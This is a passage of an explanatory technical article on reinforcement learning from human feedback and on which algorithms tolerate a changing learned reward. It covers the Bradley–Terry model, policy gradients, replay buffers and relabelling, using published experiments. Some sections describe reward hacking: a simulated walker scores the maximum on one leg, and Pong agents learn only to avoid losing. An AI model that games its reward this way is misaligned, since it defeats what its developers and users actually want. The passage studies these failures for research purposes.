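# Reinforcement learning with a reward learned from human feedback, and which algorithms tolerate it

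## How a reward learned from people replaces a written one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after its actions, and changes its behaviour to collect larger rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the network's output serves as the reward in place of a written formula.

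Two groups independently proposed the idea in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. It became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

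A learned reward often changes while the agent trains on it, and it is wrong in places. Researchers disagree about which training algorithms tolerate these problems best.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent picks its next action. When the environment is in state $s$, the policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A sensible policy turns the heater on when the room is colder than 70°F.

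Many actions pay off late, so the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100 steps, the effective horizon. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$. The designer can express what they want in this objective only through the reward.

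### Why written rewards fail

The reward formula is easy to write for the thermostat. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even defining success is hard for a household robot or a car in city traffic. When success can be defined, the agent may reach it too rarely to learn from it. Designers then add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success, but an agent can collect those without ever succeeding.

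*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared a hand-written reward with a learned one on the Walker, a simulated two-legged figure from a standard set of robotics benchmarks. Trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the Walker earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. More training could not have helped, because using both legs would not have raised the score. When the researchers trained the Walker on a reward learned from 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs. The demonstration was small, and the researchers served as the human judges and compared the two gaits by eye.

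The true reward expresses what people want, which in this example is a natural walk. The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on, whether someone wrote it or a network learned it. Reward misspecification is any disagreement between the two. Reward hacking is the worse case in which the policy exploits errors in the proxy, so that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

A reward learned from people's judgements of videos can reflect only what the videos show. The written rewards for several simulated robots include a penalty for large torques in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

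### The loop of acting, comparing and scoring

The simplest use of human judgement would be to have a person score every action. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes this far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues put a reward model in between, a network that learns from a small number of judgements and then scores everything else. Their system ran three processes side by side:

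1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the reward model's scores.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers that the two are impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new version goes back to the first process.

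People typically answered in three to five seconds and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when choosing the better of two clips than when scoring a single clip. The clips came from the current agent, so people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

Language models usually go through the same stages in sequence. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a recipe that Lambert describes as the foundation of later ones. People first compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model on those comparisons. They then trained the language model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts. The reward model stays fixed during this last stage. Current recipes repeat this sequence many times.

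### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how a score produces a choice. Almost everyone uses the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of clip $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

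$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Suppose the rewards in clip $A$ sum to 2 and those in clip $B$ sum to 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$ chance that the person picks $A$. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal sums give 50%. For a language model, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model normally gives each whole answer a single score.

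The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for assigning low probability to the choices people made:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big].$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose $A$ and 0 if the person chose $B$, with $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$, and a tie sets both to one half. In the worked case, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person chose $A$ and about 1.31 if the person chose $B$. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference $R(A) - R(B)$ is $P(A \succ B) - \mu_A$. The expected answer, $A$, therefore gives a slope of size 0.27, and training increases the difference, while the surprising answer, $B$, gives a slope of size 0.73, and training reduces it.

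Raters also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the clips are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so one careless click on an obvious pair can't distort the scores much.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the predicted preference between clips of equal length. If the same two clips each have 25 steps, adding 0.04 at every step raises the sums to 3 and 2, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 73%. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's offset, however many are collected.

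Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. Its best policy is to take the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is never to leave. Yet both rewards predict the same choices between equally long clips from inside the maze. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as a weakness of the summed-reward model wherever episodes can differ in length. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for another reason, because when an episode ends reveals information about the task. Their change also made the added constant harmless, since every policy then collects it the same number of times.

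With language models, the learned reward's offset can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers only within a prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only where comparisons link the items or their features. If a dataset compares poems only with other poems, a poem's score is weak evidence of how it ranks against a piece of code.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparison data could reveal about a reward. If raters never erred, the data could not determine the reward's scale, because doubling every reward would leave all their choices the same. If raters err more often on close pairs, exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, the frequency of their errors determines the scale. An option preferred 73% of the time then has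 a reward 1 higher than the alternative, and an option preferred 88% of the time has a reward 2 higher.

Those numbers still depend on an assumed level of noise. A more general version of the formula divides the rewards by a "temperature", which represents how erratic the raters are. Rewards of 2 and 1 at temperature 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 20 and 10 at temperature 10. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that, in general, multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers usually fix the temperature at 1, which sets the scale of the rewards by convention.

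Implementations normalise the learned reward because its scale is "arbitrary", as Christiano and colleagues put it. They shifted the rewards to a mean of zero and set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. They could equally have adjusted the learning rate and other settings whose effect depends on the size of the reward.

### Two ways of learning from a reward

Once the reward model supplies numbers, an algorithm has to turn them into a better policy. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. They sample behaviour from the policy, raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected, and lower the probability of the rest. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, and without discounting, the direction of the update is

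$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. The second sets how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Lambert's derivation starts from the probability of a sequence of states and actions, which is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and the algorithm needs no model of the environment. It also does not need to differentiate the reward, which enters only as a number that multiplies each update.

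The term $b(s_t)$ is the baseline. Subtracting it reduces the randomness of individual updates. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the first factor averages to zero. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected return from the state, which makes $G_t - b(s_t)$ an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state.

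Suppose a language model writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. With the average score of 3 as the baseline, the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Adding 10 to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, so the offset that comparisons cannot determine does not affect this update. The scale does affect it, since doubling the scores doubles the gradient.

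The other route goes through the Q-function, which gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big].$$

An agent that knew this function could simply favour the actions with the highest values. In practice a second network, the critic, estimates it. Waiting for complete returns would be slow and noisy, so the critic trains towards a target that combines one observed reward with its own estimate of everything that follows:

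$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s', a')\big], \qquad \text{loss} = \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's next action. If the reward is 1, the discount factor 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the next step 5, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. Researchers call such a target bootstrapped because it is computed partly from the critic's own estimate. Some algorithms use the value of the best available next action instead of the average over the policy's actions. The soft actor-critic algorithm that Lee and colleagues used adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.

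Bootstrapping updates the critic using its own earlier estimates, so past errors can persist. Chen and colleagues show that, in the idealised case with a known environment and a separate table entry for every state and action, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error in $Q$ by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting an error to a tenth can take about 230 rounds. The guarantee assumes a fixed reward. If the reward changes, the correct values change too, and the critic has to reduce the new error starting from its current estimates.

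Many policy-gradient methods also train a critic to provide baselines. The critic's estimates affect the size and direction of each update, but the actions still come from the policy's probabilities.

### Fresh experience and stored experience

The policy-gradient formula averages over the behaviour of the current policy. Experience from an older policy contains the wrong mixture of actions, so on-policy methods collect new behaviour, learn from it and throw it away. Lambert places the best-known algorithms for language models in this group, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

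The bootstrapped target requires only the reward and next state that followed a given action from experience, and these are equally useful whichever policy took the action. Off-policy methods therefore store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times, which greatly reduces how much they must interact with the environment.

Rewards stored in the replay buffer stay valid if the reward function is fixed, but a learned reward changes during training. Each entry keeps the score from the version of the reward model that was current when the agent acted, so the critic trains on a mixture of old and new scores. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the stored rewards after every update of the reward model, a step called relabelling.

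### The penalty for moving away

Lambert lists several differences between reinforcement learning on a language model and on a robot. With a language model, the prompt is treated as the state and the complete answer as a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, one score covers the whole answer, and there is usually no discounting. The policy also starts as a capable model already trained on a vast amount of text, whereas a robot's policy typically starts from random settings.

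Developers want to keep those abilities while the reward rises, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy. For prompts $x$, answers $y$ and reward model $r$, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

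KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers from the new policy. If those answers are typically twice as likely under the new policy as under the reference, the divergence is about 0.69, and the penalty is $\beta$ times that. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

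This objective has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 2 and 1. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, even if the constant differs between prompts. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the reward model's arbitrary scale helps determine how far the policy can move from the reference.

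The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, although the developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, left it out. It limits how far the policy can change in pursuit of a mistaken score, but does not correct the mistake in the reward model.

### Three faults that share the same names

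Papers use the terms drift, non-stationarity or misspecification for problems with a learned reward, often without making clear which of three separate faults is involved. These faults have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

A changing reward is a reward function that is updated while the policy trains on it. The same clip might score 0.8 before an update and 0.3 after it. Normalisation can change scores further, since each clip's score then depends on the mean and spread of the others. The new reward may well be better, but the change still causes trouble for any algorithm that has stored old scores or built estimates on them. Christiano and colleagues were describing this problem when they wrote that the reward function "may be non-stationary".

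A reward model becomes stale when its scoring stays fixed while the policy changes. It learned from clips of an early, clumsy agent, and the agent now does things that no rater saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. The researchers attributed this to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning a shift in which situations the agent visits. The paper also uses "nonstationarity" for changes in the reward itself.

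Correcting one of these two faults worsens the other. Collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model corrects staleness, but every refit changes the reward. The basic language-model recipe freezes the reward model during reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward stable but makes it less reliable as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on.

A reward can also be wrong from the start, even on the behaviour that raters compared. The benchmark formula for the Walker was wrong in this way, and a learned reward can be too if its training assumes that people choose by summed reward. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the summed reward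 favours the car that is about to crash, although people probably prefer the other. In a simple grid-world driving task, the researchers found that how far each clip fell short of the best possible behaviour explained human choices better than summed reward did.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry formula, so if people favour $A$ over $B$ with log-odds of 1, and $B$ over $C$ with log-odds of 1, they must favour $A$ over $C$ with log-odds of 2. If the measured value is 0.5, no scores can fit all three comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that such mismatches are normal when raters examine some pairs more closely than others and otherwise fall back on habits. The fitted scores are then a compromise, which can reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. A consistent habit, such as preferring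 concise answers, is harder to detect because it fits the formula perfectly. A good fit to the comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix a reward that was wrong from the start, because the new comparisons repeat the error. This is the main practical reason to distinguish such a reward from a stale one, even though both count as misspecified. Measurements can distinguish these two problems from a reward that is still changing. If two successive versions of the reward model give the same clip different scores, the reward is changing. If one fixed version agrees with careful human judges on early behaviour but not on recent behaviour, it is stale. If it also disagrees with them on early behaviour, the error was present before the policy changed.

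## The case for on-policy policy gradients

Christiano and colleagues could have used any reinforcement learning algorithm to train their agents on the reward model's scores. They chose policy gradients because they expected the reward to change during training and wanted methods "robust to changes in the reward function". The paper gives this reasoning in two sentences with one citation, but the rest of the argument follows from how the updates work.

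### Why fresh experience helps

An on-policy algorithm discards each batch of experience after learning from it, so when the reward model changes, the next batch contains only scores from the updated model.

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and the reward model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, so updates raise the probability of A. New comparisons then lower A's score to 0.3. In the next batch, A scores below the average of the two, so its advantage is negative and the update lowers its probability.

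A critic that learns from a replay buffer reacts more slowly. If nine tenths of the stored entries for A still carry the old score, their average is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, and the critic keeps rating A above B although the reward model now scores B higher. Emptying the buffer would only partly solve the problem, because the critic's estimate also takes time to move. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the new score, the estimate for A needs nine updates to fall below 0.5.

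Old information can therefore persist in stored rewards and in learned estimates. On-policy training removes the stored rewards, but it removes the learned estimates only if the algorithm has no critic, and both algorithms in the 2017 experiments had one.

### What still lags

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which looks at up to five rewards and asks the critic about everything after them:

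$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from state $s$. An outdated $V(s_t)$ does little harm because it is only a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update. An outdated $V(s_{t+5})$ is worse because the update uses it in place of rewards the agent has not yet collected. Suppose a region of a game was worth 10 under the old reward model and is worth 2 under the new one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads there in five steps gets about 7.6 points too much credit until the critic learns the new value.

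The researchers trained the robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They set $\lambda = 0.97$, which blends estimates that look different distances ahead, about 33 steps on average, before relying on the critic. The robot runs therefore depended less on old value estimates than the Atari runs did. Among the language-model algorithms Lambert describes, PPO has the same lag because it trains a critic, while REINFORCE and GRPO avoid it because they don't.

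The policy is also slow to change, because its probabilities are the result of every past update, including updates towards rewards that the reward model has since revised. For a policy that chooses between two actions by a softmax and picks A with probability $p$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the preference for A is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

The factor in front is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller. An agent that has become nearly certain of A will therefore be slow to abandon it after the reward model starts scoring B higher. It also tries B only once in a hundred visits, and a batch without B gives the algorithm nothing to compare A with.

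Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem. TRPO normally relies on its limit on each update to keep the agent exploring, and they warned that this can be inadequate when the reward changes. They therefore added an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices varied, with a weight of 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where it was 0.001. They left every other setting of both reinforcement learning algorithms at values known to work with ordinary rewards.

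### The precedent from imitation learning

The citation in support of policy gradients is to Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their agent has to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. It receives no reward and can't ask the expert for more examples. A second network, the discriminator, supplies a reward by learning to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the agent, and it trains to maximise

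$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The agent's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$. Behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the agent with 90% confidence earns about 0.11, and behaviour that it cannot attribute either way earns 0.69.

In each round, the agent generates new behaviour. The discriminator takes one training step on this behaviour and the demonstrations, and TRPO then updates the policy using the updated discriminator's scores for the same batch. The reward changes every round, but each policy update uses scores from only one version of the discriminator.

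In adversarial imitation, old scores go out of date even if the discriminator was perfect when it gave them. The ideal discriminator compares how often the agent and the expert take an action in a given situation, so an action that the agent overuses earns a low reward until the agent uses it less. In learning from comparisons, the reward model estimates people's preferences, which may stay the same while the estimate improves. An old score is then a worse estimate of the same quantity. Adversarial imitation is in this respect a harder test of whether an algorithm can tolerate a changing reward.

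Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the harder physics tasks, the agent almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of demonstration data. Plain supervised copying never got above 60% on the humanoid, although it needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. The method needed roughly as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts on the true, fixed reward, so a reward that changed every round evidently did not make learning much slower.

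This is good evidence that a policy gradient can follow a changing reward, but it does not show that other algorithms can't. The two rival methods that learned a reward also used TRPO, so the experiment never varied the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and Ermon chose TRPO for a different reason, to stop noise in the gradient from moving the policy too far. The discriminator also had fresh data from the agent in every round, whereas a reward model gets new data only after people make comparisons.

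### Feedback that depends on the current policy

A separate line of work arrived at policy gradients by studying how people give feedback, though it began with a method that doesn't use them. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the trainer is assumed to have considered the action's consequences already.

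TAMER learned quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. Knox and Stone already suspected that human feedback was "a moving target", since trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. They wanted a prediction method that could adjust, but did not test the suspicion.

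*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants rated each of the dog's steps from −50 to 50 as it walked to a goal while avoiding certain squares. In the first two rounds, some participants saw the dog behave badly, others saw it do all right, and the rest saw it do well. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. Its first step earned an average of 9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had already seen the same route, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

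The researchers concluded that people's feedback resembles an advantage, because it reflects how an action compares with what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent almost always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about −1 and deserves criticism. If the agent settles on the middle action, that action's advantage falls to zero, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as the agent learns.

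A policy gradient multiplies each update by an advantage, so the human's feedback $f_t$ can take its place:

$$\Delta\theta \propto f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

MacGlashan and colleagues called the resulting algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Human feedback replaces the learned critic, so no critic has to be kept up to date with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later applied the same update to Minecraft, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1.

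The COACH paper also directly tests a policy-gradient method against a value-based one, which the 2017 work on comparisons does not. It simulates three kinds of trainer in a small grid world and runs each combination of trainer and algorithm 99 times. The value-based method is Q-learning, which learns $Q(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest estimate.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
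|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on squares to avoid | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback also affected earlier actions |
| Extra praise for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided ending the episode | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over the current policy | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

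The bottom row is the relevant one because its feedback changes with the policy. Q-learning had no replay buffer in this test, so stored rewards cannot explain its trouble. Once an agent always takes a certain action, that action's advantage is exactly zero. COACH makes no update when the feedback is zero, so it keeps the behaviour. Q-learning treats the zero as a reward to learn from, which can lower its estimate of an action it had just learned was good.

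TAMER had a similar problem on a real robot. A trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. A single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

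The grid-world result favours COACH partly by design, since the simulated trainer gave exactly the feedback that COACH assumes. But when Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later ran Q-learning on advantage feedback in a 10-by-10 grid, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, it appeared to converge. They had no proof that it would converge in general and suggested that gradually lowering its learning rate might help. Small grid worlds don't settle whether value-based methods can handle feedback that changes with the policy.

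Shah and colleagues also found a fault in COACH itself. It ignores the discount factor, so it counts distant rewards in full. In their example, one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the other gives 10 immediately. The slower route is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH favours it at any $\gamma$. Their corrected variant, E-COACH, provably converges when the feedback consists of task rewards, praise for correct actions or advantages, though only to a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof assumes that the trainer is consistent.

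The argument from COACH applies only loosely to a reward model trained on comparisons. A person choosing the better of two clips need not consider how the agent usually behaves, and any shift in the person's standards affects both clips equally. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari raters to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. The reward in their system changed mainly because the reward model kept learning. They cited COACH as earlier work on human feedback, not as a reason to use policy gradients. They also noted that COACH's agent can learn only while a person is giving feedback, which is impractical for Atari games.

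### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the agents they trained on human comparisons and used it only to measure those agents' results. For each task, they compared these agents with agents trained on comparisons that a program made from the true reward, and with agents trained directly on the true reward. The human raters were contractors, who spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task.

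On the eight robot tasks, TRPO with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot. There they were more useful, because the raters were told to favour clips in which it stood upright. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. The conference version of the paper adds that differences in reward scale or the use of entropy regularisation may have contributed.

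The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, A2C matched or nearly matched training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. In Qbert, though, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and the raters rewarded any progress towards doing so.

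The same system also learned behaviour without a written reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

These results show that policy gradients can work while the reward is still being learned from human feedback. However, the human-feedback scores come from a single run per task, while the scores for the other conditions are averages of three or five runs. Training on learned rewards was also less stable than training on the true reward, even where the average result was similar. The experiments do not separate the effects of changes in the reward from those of errors in it.

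### The safeguards around the algorithm

The researchers did not rely on the policy gradient alone to cope with the changing reward. Besides the entropy bonus, they took several measures that made the changes smaller or less harmful:

- They averaged the outputs of three reward models after normalising each one. Normalisation also keeps the critic's existing estimates on roughly the same scale as the new rewards.
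- They collected comparisons of random behaviour before reinforcement learning began. These made up a quarter of the total for the robots and numbered 500 for each Atari game. For Atari they also trained the reward model on them for 200 passes, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model.
- They asked for comparisons less often as training went on. The rate fell to half after about 2 million steps for the robots and 5 million frames for Atari, and to a tenth after 45 million Atari frames.

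The researchers' use of "irreversibly" is an important concession. They thought a bad reward at the start could do permanent damage that fresh scores would not undo, as one would expect if the policy stops trying alternatives before the reward improves.

On Atari, however, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence when the agent reached unfamiliar situations. This kept the reward model more up to date but made the reward change more. The falling rate of comparisons was a similar compromise between having an accurate reward early and being able to adapt it later.

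Christiano and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, including the group of reward models, the regularisation and the comparisons collected during training. They did not report a test without the normalisation, the entropy bonus or the early training of the reward model, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the stability came from policy gradients and how much from these safeguards.

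### A choice without a comparison

The paper also never trains a value-based method on the learned reward. Its closest comparison is a remark that the human-trained Enduro agent did about as well as DQN, a well-known form of deep Q-learning, which had learned from the game's own fixed score. A fair test would have changed only the learning algorithm and kept the reward model, the comparisons and the amount of experience the same. Without that test, the results fit the view that policy gradients are unusually tolerant of a changing reward no better than the view that most good algorithms would have tolerated it, given the same safeguards.

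Later papers often state the claim more strongly than the original did. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they focused on policy gradients because researchers had applied them successfully to problems with changing rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues argue in their survey that policy gradients suit changing rewards better than value-based methods do. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes PPO as "more robust to the non-stationarity in rewards" and soft actor-critic as not robust.

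Lee and colleagues made the same criticism of soft actor-critic and traced the problem to its reuse of past experience, but they kept the algorithm and relabelled that experience.

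## The case for off-policy learning with recomputed rewards

The states and actions in a replay buffer stay valid when the reward model changes, so the newest version can score them again at any time. Several research groups have therefore kept using off-policy learning for its data efficiency and recomputed the rewards.

### How old scores distort the critic

Suppose a robot keeps repeating an action that leaves it where it was, so it collects the same reward at every step. Four successive versions of the reward model scored this action 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the replay buffer holds equally many entries with each score. A critic that minimises squared error settles on the average of its targets. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimate solves

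$$Q = \frac{0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1}{4} + 0.9\,Q, \qquad \text{so } Q = 5.$$

Under the newest reward model, the correct value is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. The stored scores average 0.4 too high, and the critic adds up this error over an effective horizon of ten steps, so its estimate is 4 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same scores would make the estimate 40 too high.

Relabelling changes every stored score to 0.1, and the equation then has the correct solution, 1. But the critic's estimate is still 5, so its next target is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$, followed by 4.24 and 3.92. Each full round of updates removes a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error from 4 to below 0.4 takes 22 rounds. These rounds reuse stored experience, so they require computation but no further interaction with the environment.

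The delay is often less harmful than it looks, because the agent only compares actions, and an error that is the same for every action doesn't change its choice. Errors that differ between actions can change the choice, for instance when most entries for one action are old and most for another are new.

### Training without relabelling

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly off-policy training can go when the reward changes constantly and nobody recomputes the stored scores. They trained teams of three agents with QMIX, a form of Q-learning that combines one value estimate per agent into an estimate for the team. In their main task, each agent has to cover a different landmark without colliding with the others. The researchers added a small shaping reward, which encourages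 progress, to the task's own reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

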